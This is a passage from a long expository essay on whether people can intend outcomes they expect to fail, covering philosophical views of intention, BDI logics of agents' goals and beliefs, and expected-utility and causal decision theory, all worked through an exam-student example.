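Archer proposes that the man intends to try to return the books and intends to try to renew them. Holton had dismissed this idea because someone who arrives home with the books still in his bag has not even tried to return them. Archer answers that intending to try is different from trying. For example, a person who decides to kick a ball but has a stroke before moving did intend to kick it. Archer also objects that Holton has only described the situations that partial intentions were meant to explain, where someone reasonably has competing plans for the same end.

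Whether or not we need partial intentions for such cases, Holton's definition does not cover the exam student. She is unsure whether her plan for passing will work, but she has no alternative plan, so her intention, if she has one, is not partial in his sense.

### "I will probably go to the store"

Lennertz starts with an everyday remark. On a free Sunday, your roommate tells you there are no eggs, and you reply, "I will go to the store today." You seem to express both an intention to go and a belief that you will. On a busy Friday the eggs have run out again, and this time you say, "I will *probably* go to the store today."

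Someone could use this sentence without expressing any intention. A habitual sleepwalker who usually ends up at the store could say it purely as a forecast. But on Friday you do seem to have committed yourself to something. If you now lent your car to a friend for the whole day, knowing you needed it to get to the store, your roommate could reasonably complain. Lennertz considers whether you have expressed a conditional intention, such as an intention to go if you finish your other errands. But your roommate understands you despite having no way of knowing what the condition is.

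Two explanations remain. You may have an ordinary intention to go without believing that you will, because if you had believed it you would have left out "probably". The success-belief thesis is then false. Or you may have a partial intention, which does not fully commit you to going. In that case, intending to do something does not always commit a person to doing it. Lennertz does not choose between them. A determined cognitivist can opt for partial intentions, but has to explain what makes them intentions if they lack the commitment that distinguishes intending from wanting.

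The argument covers only people who think they will probably succeed. "It is improbable that I will go to the store today" does not normally express an intention, and Lennertz quotes Alfred Mele's observation that English speakers are reluctant to attribute intentions to people who rate their chances as less than even. It is odd for the student to say "I intend to pass, but I probably won't", though "I'm trying to pass, but I probably won't" sounds normal. In ordinary English, it seems easier to describe people as aiming at unlikely outcomes than as intending them.

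### Bratman's two video games

Bratman argued on other grounds that someone can aim at an outcome without intending it. His paper *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) describes an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, steering a missile towards a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that he can hit either target but not both. Hitting one ends both games and earns a reward, but if both missiles are about to hit, both games shut down and he hits neither.

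Playing both games can still be sensible. Suppose that each missile has a 0.30 chance of being on course to hit, independently of the other, and that the games shut down whenever both are. The chance that exactly one hits is 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42. The chance of a shutdown is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. By playing only one game he would have a 0.30 chance of the reward, so he does better by playing both. Now suppose that he hits target 1. Bratman's argument runs as follows:

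1. The player hit target 1 through his own skill, in just the way he was trying to, so he hit it intentionally.
2. Suppose that doing something intentionally always requires intending to do it. Then he intended to hit target 1.
3. His attitude to target 2 was exactly the same, so he intended to hit target 2 as well.
4. It is irrational to have intentions that one knows one cannot carry out together.
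5. The player was not irrational.
6. So he did not have both intentions, and since there was no difference between them, he had neither. The supposition in step 2 is false.

The argument relies only on the rule in step 4, which is weaker than a requirement that the player believe he will succeed. Most people accept the weaker rule because intentions are supposed to fit together into a plan. According to Bratman, the player is guided by a *desire* to hit target 1. The desire controls how he steers and what he counts as a hit, but he does not build the rest of his plans around hitting it.

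One can try to avoid the conclusion by changing what the player intends. In a comparable example from Ginet, someone faces double doors that open in only one direction, and she does not know which. She pushes one door while pulling the other, intending to get through by one of the two methods. The player could similarly intend to hit one target or the other, which is consistent with everything he believes. But that is not an intention to hit target 1 in particular, so Bratman's distinction still holds. Those who believe in partial intentions can challenge step 4 instead. Lennertz reports that David Chan uses them to explain why the demand for consistency is sometimes less strict. Chan's approach keeps the word "intention" for the player's attitude to each target, but that attitude still guides action without meeting the usual demand.

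The consistency rule led Bratman to what he called an asymmetry thesis. Intending to do something without believing that you will do it need not be irrational. Intending to do it while believing that you will *not* do it is irrational. A plan should be one that you could carry out if the world is as you believe it to be. The rescuer's beliefs leave room for a successful rescue, but someone who has concluded that the rescue will fail has no such room. (Logicians have since built versions of this thesis into formal models of agents.)

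How this applies to the exam student depends on whether her 0.80 credence in failing amounts to a settled belief that she will fail. Alonso points out that a credence of 0.7 can be high enough to count as a belief, so a view like Pears's would allow people to intend what they believe they will not do. Bratman denies that high probability is enough for belief. A man might think he will very probably fail to move a log without believing that he will fail, because believing it would put him in a position to plan on the assumption of failure. By this test, the student cannot rationally intend to pass if she has assumed she will fail and so turned down a job that depends on the exam, but she can if she has kept the offer open and only looked up the resit date. In either case, she can aim at a pass, as the player aims at each target.

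### Intending the impossible

A few philosophers hold that people can intend even what they believe to be impossible. Anscombe mentioned a man who is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture and yet is determined not to. Irving Thalberg described a lifeguard who tries to revive a swimmer, wrongly convinced that the swimmer has drowned. In an example from Kirk Ludwig, a driver tries to start his car to pacify an angry neighbour whom it is blocking in, although he believes that the battery is dead.

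In *Impossible Intentions*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri tested whether ordinary people would attribute such intentions. In their first experiment, 540 American adults read one of five stories in which a character called an action possible or impossible and then announced that he or she would do it. Participants rated their agreement that the character intended to do it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 6.32 when the character thought the action possible and 5.25 when the character thought it impossible, still well above the midpoint of 4.

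In the second experiment, participants' answers depended on the options they were given. They read about Sabrina, a physicist who says that a proof is impossible but that she will solve it. When they had to choose between "does intend" and "does not intend", 62 of 66 said that she did. Another group chose between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends", and only 32 of 69 said that she actually did. When Sabrina thought that the proof was possible, 72 of 78 chose "actually does intend". In a third experiment, the character's behaviour gave stronger evidence of intention, and participants attributed real intentions even with the more demanding options. The results are good evidence that ordinary speakers do not find it contradictory to say that someone intends what she believes is impossible. They are weaker evidence about the psychology of such agents, because a reader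 may accept that Sabrina calls the proof impossible and still suspect that she thinks she has a small chance.

*Trying the Impossible* (Ludwig 1995) replies to a more fundamental difficulty, raised by Fred Adams. If people can try to do what they believe impossible, something has to make their action an attempt at that outcome and not at another. Otherwise it seems that Ludwig could try to fly across the Atlantic by typing the summary of his paper. The driver with the dead battery at least turns the key, which is how one normally starts a car. But he does so to calm his neighbour, and would presumably stop if the neighbour went indoors. This suggests that his goal is to calm the neighbour, though Ludwig could insist that the driver is also trying to start the car, as a means to that goal.

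Adams's difficulty does not arise for the original exam student. Her studying is an attempt to pass because she believes it raises her chance from 0.05 to 0.20 and she studies for that reason. This explanation would not apply if she believed her chance was 0 either way.

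## Goals and beliefs in logical models of agents

Anyone who builds a formal model of an agent has to decide which combinations of goals and beliefs to permit. Around 1990, computer scientists who had read Bratman began to write explicit rules for this. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) wanted principles that would specify artificial agents and also approximate a theory of human action. Their model and its main rival both use settled belief and include a realism constraint, a rule that goals must fit what the agent believes possible. Whether the exam student may have passing as a goal depends on the wording of this rule and on how the modeller turns the student's credences into beliefs.

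### Worlds for beliefs and worlds for goals

In Cohen and Levesque's model, a possible world is one complete course of events. An agent's *belief worlds* are the worlds compatible with everything she believes, and she believes a statement if it is true in all of them. If it is true in some and false in others, she has no settled view. Her *goal worlds* are the worlds compatible with what she has chosen, and her goals are the statements true in all of them. Each set must contain at least one world, which rules out contradictory beliefs and contradictory goals.

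Suppose the college has already printed the student's exam paper. She has a credence of 0.05 that it is easy and she will pass even without studying, 0.15 that it is fair and she will pass only if she studies, and 0.80 that it is too hard for her either way. Her chance of passing is therefore the usual 0.20 if she studies and 0.05 if she does not. The three possible papers and her two options give six belief worlds, and she passes in three of them. The model does not represent her credences, because a world is either in the set of belief worlds or not.

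### Every goal world is a belief world

Cohen and Levesque's realism constraint requires every goal world to be a belief world. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, describe the resulting goals as desires filtered by the agent's beliefs about feasibility. Passing can be the student's goal because she can take the three worlds in which she passes as her goal worlds. A single such world would be enough, however low her credence in it.

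The constraint also has a stranger consequence:

1. Suppose the student believes that the exam hall will be cold. The hall is then cold in all her belief worlds.
2. Every goal world is one of her belief worlds.
3. So the hall is cold in all her goal worlds.
4. By the definition of a goal, a cold hall is one of her goals.

The same reasoning applies to anything she believes is inevitable. If she believed that she would fail, failing would be one of her goals, and passing could not be, because she cannot both pass and fail in the same world. "Goal" here has a broader meaning than usual, closer to "part of the future she has accepted". The hall is cold and she passes in all her goal worlds, and only her belief worlds show which of these she considers inevitable.

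Cohen and Levesque defined commitment with a narrower notion, the persistent goal. As Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets it out, an agent has a persistent goal that p if

- she has the goal that p will be true later,
- she believes that p is not true now, and
- she will not give up the goal before she believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

They then defined an intention as a persistent goal that the agent must achieve through her own action and in roughly the way she had in mind. The student's persistent goal of passing would survive a fall in her chances from 0.20 to 0.001, as long as she still passed in at least one of her belief worlds. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, considered this too rigid, since a man who intends to go to Mars may sensibly give up when he discovers how unpleasant the training is.

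### The dentist and the branching future

The realism constraint can wrongly turn an expected side effect into a goal. Suppose a patient wants a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. Each of her goal worlds is a belief world in which she gets a filling, and every such world also contains pain, so pain becomes one of her goals too. Logicians call this the side-effect problem.

Persistence provides a partial escape. If the patient might later learn of a painless method, she could then drop the "goal" of pain without believing it either achieved or impossible, so pain was never a *persistent* goal. But Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, point out that this does not help a patient who will always believe that fillings hurt. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.)

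In Rao and Georgeff's own model, each world is a tree with a single past and a branching future. An outcome is inevitable if it occurs on every branch and optional if it occurs on at least one. They replaced the realism constraint with *strong realism*, which requires each belief world to have a pruned version among the goal worlds, with the same facts but possibly fewer branches. Suppose the patient's goal is to get her tooth filled. Each of her belief worlds then has a pruned version with a branch on which she gets the filling, and that branch must also exist in the original belief world. She therefore must believe that some course of events leads to a filling, but she need not believe that events will take that course.

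The patient may also have goal worlds that correspond to none of her belief worlds, because the rule does not apply in reverse. In one of these, the filling might be painless, although she is convinced that no filling is. Pain is then not in all of her goal worlds, so it is not a goal. She still believes that the filling will hurt, and can take a painkiller with her. For the same reason, the student no longer has to adopt a cold exam hall as a goal.

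Strong realism, however, allows fewer doubtful goals. If the student's paper is hard, no branch leads to a pass. Since she has not ruled out a hard paper, some of her belief worlds contain no branch on which she passes, so under strong realism she cannot have passing as a goal. But Rao and Georgeff also let an attempt succeed on one branch and fail on another within the same tree. If the student knew that the paper was fair and doubted only whether she would remember the material, every belief world could contain a branch on which she passes, and the goal would be allowed. Her credence in passing could be 0.20 in both cases. It is hard to see why she may aim to pass when she is unsure about her memory but not when she is unsure about a paper that has already been set.

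*Heterogeneous BDI Agents I* (Fasli, 2001) describes agents that obey strong realism as very cautious. Such caution might suit an air-traffic controller, but an agent that trades shares has to be "bold", meaning that it adopts intentions it does not believe achievable in every belief world. Fasli notes that a third rule from Rao and Georgeff's work, *weak realism*, permits this. It requires only that the sets of belief worlds and goal worlds overlap.

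| Rule | What it requires | May the student aim to pass if the paper is already printed? | Must the patient aim at pain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Every goal world is a belief world | Yes | Yes |
| Strong realism | Every belief world has a pruned version among the goal worlds | No | No |
| Weak realism | At least one world is both a belief world and a goal world | Yes | No |

Weak realism gives the most plausible answers in both cases. It doesn't require the agent to adopt her predictions as goals, and it lets her pursue anything that she has not ruled out.

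### When an agent gives up

Rao and Georgeff also describe three *commitment strategies*, which determine how long an agent keeps an intention.

- With *blind* commitment, he keeps the intention until he believes he has caught the train. If he sees it leave without him, he goes on intending to catch it.
- With *single-minded* commitment, he also gives up once he no longer believes that catching the train is an option.
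- With *open-minded* commitment, he keeps the intention only while catching the train is still one of his goals, so he may also stop because he has decided not to travel.

Agents can mix these strategies. Rao and Georgeff were especially interested in an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. A student of this kind could decide that she no longer wanted the qualification, but while she still wanted it, she would not keep redesigning her revision timetable.

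Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent does not give up just because an outcome has become less likely, but she may give up as soon as she stops believing that she can achieve it. Under Cohen and Levesque's rule, however, an agent keeps a persistent goal until she believes that she will never achieve it. If the student begins to suspect that the paper is too hard for anyone, this doubt is enough to release her from a single-minded commitment, but not from a persistent goal.

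### How high a credence counts as a belief

Neither model has a rule for handling a credence of 0.80 in failing. One simple proposal is that an agent believes whatever she gives a credence at or above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, the student who studies believes that she will fail. She then passes in none of her belief worlds, so under Cohen and Levesque's constraint she cannot have passing as a goal. If the threshold is 0.9, she has no settled belief about the result and may aim to pass, even though her chances and desires are the same.

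The table applies the rule to her, to the traveller running for his train and to Bess, the cancer patient in the drug trial.

| Person | Credence in failure | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.80 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Traveller | 0.98 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Bess | 0.99 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

Rao and Georgeff's trees can allow some goals that the agent expects not to achieve, because they don't mark any branch as the one that events will actually follow. A student could therefore think that she will fail while still believing that a branch leads to a pass. Her goal of passing is forbidden only if the modeller turns "I will fail" into "I will inevitably fail", and a high credence in failing is no reason to do that. But if she believes that the printed paper is too hard for her, the goal is still forbidden,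 because failure is inevitable in all her belief worlds.

Thresholds also lead to the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with five tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.80 chance of losing, the same as the student's chance of failing. With a threshold of 0.75, an agent believes of each ticket that it will lose, so no ticket wins in any of her belief worlds. But she is also certain that one ticket will win, so no world fits all her beliefs, although the model requires at least one. Raising the threshold to 0.9 solves the problem for five tickets but not for twenty, each of which has a 0.95 chance of losing. For any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction.

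The exam itself can serve as the lottery. Suppose the examiner gives a whole-number mark from 0 to 100 and the student's credence in any particular mark is at most 0.10. With a threshold of 0.9, she believes of each possible mark that she will not get it, but she also believes that she will get one of them. The threshold that allowed her to aim at a pass therefore makes her beliefs about the exam result inconsistent.

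If only certainty counts as belief, the contradiction disappears and realism excludes only outcomes with a credence of 0. But agents then believe very little. Petra could not believe that she will be in Paris, because she knows that airlines sometimes go on strike. Alternatively, one can deny, as Bratman did, that credence alone determines belief. On that view, a credence of 0.80 is not enough to determine whether the student may aim to pass. A ban on pursuing what one has ruled out is plausible, but adding a threshold extends the ban to long shots, and that extension needs a separate defence.

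### Success through persistence alone

Cohen and Levesque's treatment of persistence has a flaw that is easiest to see with improbable goals. They proved a theorem about when persistent goals come true, which depends on an assumption that no agent pursues a goal forever. Applied to a student who can resit an exam as often as she likes, the argument is as follows:

1. The student has a persistent goal of passing, so she will drop it only when she believes that she has passed or that she never will.
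2. She will drop it eventually, because nobody pursues a goal forever.
3. Before she drops it, she never comes to believe that she will never pass.
4. So at some point she will believe that she has passed.
5. She never believes that she has passed unless she has.
6. Therefore she will pass.

The argument does not require the agent to do anything to achieve the goal. In a 1992 critique that Creel quotes, Singh imagines having the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. If Singh never rules this out and would not be mistaken about it, the theorem implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither man does anything to get him there.

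The problem comes from combining the first two steps. The model allows an agent to drop a goal in only two ways and also requires that she eventually drop it, so if one way is ruled out, the other must occur. Singh observes in *Combining Intentions and Know-How* that a change in an agent's state of mind cannot force external events to occur. The chapter raises the same objection to Rao and Georgeff's proof that committed agents with true beliefs achieve their ends. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged that their proof did not depend on whether the agent acted on her intentions.

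Singh's alternative theorem guarantees success only if the agent has know-how as well as intention, and uses it. Someone who intends to swim across a river won't succeed if he walks away from the bank, or if the only way he knows to cross is by a bridge. Know-how here means having a strategy that will work whatever happens, at least under normal conditions. The exam student has no such strategy, so the theorem does not imply that she will pass, which is the right result for someone with a 0.20 chance.

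Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in a 2007 paper also called *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, repaired Cohen and Levesque's theory by distinguishing two kinds of intention. A *weak* intention is an agent's persistent goal of achieving something herself. A *strong* intention adds the belief that a particular action she is now taking will achieve it. They also ruled out endless procrastination by assuming that an agent with a persistent goal will eventually form a strong intention, unless she comes to believe that the goal is out of reach. She then succeeds only if she is right that her action will work.

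This assumption rules out the case in which Kohl reaches the summit while everyone involved stays at home. But it also rules out some ordinary successes. Suppose the student works hard, sits the exam still thinking she will probably fail, and learns from a letter that she has passed. She had a persistent goal and never believed it was out of reach, but she also never believed that what she was doing would produce a pass, so the new assumption excludes her case. The repair in effect brings back the success-belief thesis, at least for the strong intentions that lead to action.

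### Grading beliefs and goals

A different approach is to give beliefs and goals degrees. da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, in *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation* (2010), assign each world a degree of *possibility* from 0 to 1. The possibility of a statement is that of the most possible world in which it is true. The agent believes a statement to the degree that its negation is *not* possible:

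B(fail) = 1 − Π(pass)

Here B stands for degree of belief and Π for possibility. If passing has a possibility of 0.3, the student believes to degree 0.7 that she will fail. These degrees are not probabilities, because the possibilities of passing and failing need not add up to 1. Someone who knows nothing about an exam would give both a possibility of 1.

Because of this difference, the lottery paradox does not arise. All the tickets in a fair lottery are equally possible, so each ticket's winning has a possibility of 1, and the agent believes to degree 0 that any particular ticket will lose. She avoids the contradiction, but her degrees of belief no longer reflect that a ticket in a huge lottery is a worse bet than one in a small lottery.

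The model also replaces the all-or-nothing realism constraint with a graded one. If an agent adopts a goal at possibility level γ, the goal has a possibility of at least γ, so she can believe to a degree of at most 1 − γ that it will not happen. At a level of 0.3, for example, the student can aim to pass while believing to degree 0.7 that she will fail. The model allows the dental patient to want a filling without wanting the pain, however firmly she believes that the filling will cause pain.

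The procedure for choosing goals makes little use of this tolerance. An agent first looks for something desirable among the fully possible outcomes and considers less possible ones only if she finds nothing. In da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's example, a researcher named Dr Gent has had a conference paper accepted, and his unreliable co-author says he can no longer go to present it. Dr Gent adopts the goal of paying the registration fee, which he must pay in any case, but not yet the goal of travelling to the conference himself, since his co-author may change his mind.

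This caution is reasonable for Dr Gent, who can plan his trip later, but it works badly for the exam student. Suppose she wants to degree 1 to pass, and to degree 0.3 to see a film that is certainly showing tonight. Passing has a possibility of only 0.3, so it cannot be her goal at the top level. The procedure selects the goal of passing or seeing the film, which she can achieve by going to the cinema. She would make the same choice however much more she cared about the exam, because the procedure compares outcomes by possibility before it compares them by how much she wants them.

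## Choosing an action that will probably fail

Expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, considers probability and desire together instead of one before the other. It ranks actions by their expected value, calling the value of each outcome to the agent its utility and using the probabilities that would hold if she took the action. For the exam:

EU(study) = 0.20 × (100 − 10) + 0.80 × (0 − 10) = 10

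EU(don't study) = 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5

The student should therefore study, even though she expects to fail either way. Her pessimism affects the calculation only through the probabilities, and the rule doesn't give a special role to the outcome she thinks most likely.

The rule can still favour the cinema, as da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's procedure did, but the choice now depends on how much she values passing the exam. Suppose seeing the film would take the time she needs for studying. If a pass is worth 100 and the film 30, the cinema scores 0.05 × 100 + 30 = 35 and she should go. If a pass is worth 300, the cinema scores 45 and studying scores 50, so she should stay at home.

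Studying changes a student's probability of passing, even if he expects to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who overlooks this. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not bother. His mistake is to treat the result as already settled. Someone who expects to fail is especially likely to make this mistake, because once she takes failure for granted, she has only the effort left to consider.

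According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the remedy is to divide the possibilities in a way that does not depend on what the agent does. One such division is by what is on the exam paper that the college has already printed.

| Paper | Credence | Value if she studies | Value if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: she passes either way | 0.05 | 90 | 100 |
| Fair: she passes only if she studies | 0.15 | 90 | 0 |
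| Too hard: she fails either way | 0.80 | −10 | 0 |

The scores are again 10 and 5. Studying is a waste of effort with two of the three papers, which together have a probability of 0.85. It is still the better choice, because she would lose only 10 with either of those papers and gain 90 with the fair one.

### When an unlikely success is worth pursuing

If the effort costs the same whether or not she passes, she should study when

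(chance of passing with study − chance without) × value of passing > cost of studying

If studying raises a student's chance of passing by 0.15 and a pass is worth 100, she should study as long as the effort is a loss of less than 15. Another student has a 0.90 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.89 chance if she doesn't. She expects to pass, but studying would gain her only 0.01 × 100 = 1 and lose her 10 in effort, so she should not study. A traveller who thinks he has a 0.02 chance of catching his train if he runs, and none if he walks, should run if catching it is worth 100 and the effort of running is a loss of 1.

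In these cases, only the difference between two probabilities matters, not how high they are. Their level also matters if failing feels worse after making an effort. Suppose the burden of studying is 5 for the pessimistic student if she passes but 15 if she fails, because she will feel foolish. The average burden is then 0.20 × 5 + 0.80 × 15 = 13, and she should still study. If the burden is 20 when she fails, the average is 17 and she should not. People who are likely to fail are more likely to bear the larger burden, so they have a reason for caution that confident people mostly lack.

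Risk aversion can also make the level of probability matter. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, in which a separate function converts probabilities into decision weights. For a cautious agent, this function gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. Suppose the student squares her probability of passing. Studying then scores 0.04 × 100 − 10 = −6, and not studying scores 0.0025 × 100 = 0.25, so she doesn't study. If a well-prepared student's chance would rise by the same 0.15, from 0.80 to 0.95, her weighted score would rise from 64 to about 80 after subtracting 10 for studying.

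Why, then, should anyone use the plain average? An old answer is that it does best in the long run, which is little comfort to someone who will sit one exam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a different argument, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent chooses as if she were maximising expected utility whenever her preferences satisfy four axioms:

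- She can compare any two gambles.
- If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Her preference between A and B does not change if each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

Buchak's theory gives up the last of these, so the proof will not persuade anyone who shares her view of risk. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao also appeals to the long run, but for moral decisions. He argues that all but the most risk-averse agents, if they considered a decision as part of a larger series, would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. If the student faced a hundred exams like this one, she would pass about 20 by studying for all of them and about 5 by studying for none. The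 extra 15 passes would add 1,500 in value, and the studying would subtract 1,000. This gives her a reason to study for the next exam only if a single choice should follow the policy she would want for the whole series.

### Repeated attempts and giving up

Suppose a woman applies for ten jobs and has a 0.1 chance of an offer from each, independently of the others. The chance that all ten employers turn her down is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. So

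P(at least one offer) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The applicant expects each of her ten applications to fail, but she also expects to get a job. Seven applications are enough to bring her chance of getting one above 0.5. If intending an outcome requires a credence above 0.5, she can intend to get a job but cannot intend to get any particular one of the ten.

The figure of 0.65 depends on the applications being independent. Suppose instead that she suspects a fatal flaw in her CV. She has a credence of 0.5 that the CV is sound, in which case each application has a 0.2 chance of success, and 0.5 that it is fatally flawed, in which case every application will fail. Her first application still has a 0.1 chance, but the chance of at least one offer from ten is now only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 0.45, so the plan as a whole will now probably fail rather than succeed.

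The two cases also differ in when she should stop applying. Suppose an offer is worth 100, a second offer adds nothing, and each application costs 5. If the attempts are independent, the next application is always worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so she should make a tenth application even after nine rejections. If the CV may be flawed, each rejection is evidence that it is. After four rejections, her chance with the next employer is about 0.058, so she should still apply. After five, it is about 0.049, so the application is worth slightly less than it costs and she should stop sending that CV, although an offer is still possible.

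In general, an agent should give up on an outcome when no remaining plan would raise the outcome's probability enough to justify the effort and resources the plan requires. She should consider whole plans and not just the next step, since reading one chapter of a textbook may be useless without reading the one after it. Effort she has already made does not count, because nothing she does next can change it.

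It can therefore make sense to finish something that was not worth starting. Suppose the student has put in 5 of the 10 units of effort that full revision takes when she learns that the marking is stricter than she thought. Finishing now gives her a 0.12 chance of passing, stopping now gives her 0.04, and not revising at all would have given her 0.03. If she had known this at the start, full revision would have taken 10 units of effort for a gain worth 9. But finishing now takes only 5 more units for a gain worth 8, so she should carry on.

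This condition releases her much earlier than Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals, which last until she believes that she has passed or never will. It can also release someone who is doing well. The student with chances of 0.90 and 0.89 should stop studying because more study would gain almost nothing.

### Evidence of success and influence over it

"The chance of passing if she studies" can have two meanings, though so far it has had only one. In a hypothetical college, half the students are weak and half are strong. Most of the weak students study because they worry.

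| Students | Share who study | Chance of passing with study | Chance without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Strong | 20% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| All | 50% | 0.34 | 0.65 |

Studying improves every student's chances of passing, yet students who study pass 34% of the time, while those who don't pass 65% of the time. This is because four-fifths of the students who study are weak and four-fifths of those who don't are strong. Learning that a stranger has studied should therefore make one less confident that she will pass, even though studying improved her chances.

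Suppose a student at this college doesn't know whether she is weak or strong and regards herself as typical. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of passing *given* that she studies, so it recommends the action with the highest news value in Jeffrey's sense. Studying scores 34 − 10 = 24 and not studying scores 65, so according to the theory she should not study.

Causal decision theory counts only what her action would bring about. In David Lewis's version, the agent lists the possible ways in which outcomes might depend on her actions, works out how well an action would do under each, and averages the results using her present credences:

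EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ and A)

Here each K is one hypothesis about what depends on what. The student has two hypotheses, that she is weak and that she is strong, and her choice doesn't affect which is true. Studying scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 80 = 45. Not studying scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 80 = 42.5, so she should study.

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If she thinks the prediction is 95% reliable, the evidential score is $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both. But the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever it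 contains.

Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so usually leave with a million. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the causal theorist's reply that buying a business-class ticket will not make anyone rich, even though passengers in business class are richer than those in economy. The book also describes a friend who can see into the closed box and wants the agent to do well. This friend would advise taking both boxes, whatever she saw inside. Similarly, a friend who knew the student's ability would never tell her that studying would hurt her chances.

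In the college example, it seems clear that she should not skip her revision in order to resemble the strong students. But Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute between the theories. The example supports this, because real students usually know something about their own ability. If she knows that she is weak, she learns nothing new about herself from deciding to study, and both theories give 10 for studying and 5 for not studying. If she knows that she is strong, both give 80 either way, because the effort exactly offsets the value of the 0.10 gain.

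Partial knowledge may not be enough to make the theories agree. Suppose her past marks give her a credence of 0.90 that she is weak, and weak and strong students still study at the rates in the table. The evidential score is about 12 for studying and 28 for not studying. The advice changes only when she is nearly certain. At a credence of 0.99, the score is about 10 for studying and 8 for not studying. An evidential theorist can add that she may notice her own anxious urge to study. If that urge is what makes weak students study more, then studying is no further evidence of weakness once she has noticed the urge.

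The original exam student's figures of 0.20 and 0.05 describe how studying would affect the chances of someone with her known abilities, so she should study whichever theory is correct.

### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

A man needs £100 tonight for his fare home and has only £60. He can keep the £60, or stake all of it on a bet that will leave him with £100 with probability 0.20 and otherwise with nothing. The bet is worth only £20 on average. But if anything less than the full fare is useless to him, he should take the bet, since it gives him some chance of reaching his target.

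Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, showed that one can redescribe ordinary expected-utility maximisers in a similar way if the target itself is uncertain. Rescale an agent's utilities so that the worst outcome has 0 and the best has 1. Utility then rises from 0 to 1 as outcomes improve, just as the probability that an uncertain target T lies at or below a given level rises from 0 to 1. So one can write U(x) = P(T ≤ x), the probability that outcome x is good enough to meet the target. If the target is independent of the outcome, the expected utility of an action is

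Σ P(x | action) × P(T ≤ x) = P(the outcome meets the target | action)

Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved a corresponding result for the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, which derive both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. Someone watching an agent who obeyed these axioms could not tell whether she was maximising expected utility or her chance of meeting an uncertain target.

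It may sound as though utility has turned out to be a kind of prediction. The exam shows why it has not.

| Outcome | Utility | Chance that it meets the target | Credence if she studies | Credence if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass without studying | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Pass after studying | 90 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fail without studying | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Fail after studying | −10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

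A pass after studying has a 0.91 chance of being good enough, *if it happens*. Her credence that it will happen is 0.20 if she studies. To find her overall chance of meeting the target she has to combine both columns, which gives about 0.18 if she studies and 0.14 if she does not. She should study, and she will probably miss her target. The redescription turns values into probabilities, but it keeps them separate from the probabilities in her forecast. (Active-inference models use a different conversion, in which utility is the logarithm of a probability.)

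It is less clear what the target stands for. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three readings, none of which completely convinces them. The target could be what the agent would get by walking away from the decision, a minimum she needs but does not know exactly, or what someone in her position could fairly expect to win. The last reading comes closest to making utility depend on prediction, since she would learn from experience what people like her tend to get. But that forecast would be about people in her position generally, and she could still expect her own next attempt to fall short.

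Bordley and LiCalzi also consider people who adjust their targets to the outcomes they are evaluating. Suppose a student hopes for a mark of 60 but always moves her target halfway towards the mark she is evaluating. A mark of 40 lowers the target to 50, which she still misses, and a mark of 80 raises it to 70, which she still meets. Partial adjustment like this never changes which outcomes count as successes, so it gives her no reason to choose differently.

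### Tiny chances of vast gains

The condition for pursuing an unlikely outcome sets no minimum on the gain in probability. If the downside of studying is 10 units of value and studying improves a student's chance of success by one in a billion, she should study as long as success is worth more than 10 billion units. Some philosophers call this willingness to pursue arbitrarily small chances of sufficiently large gains "fanaticism".

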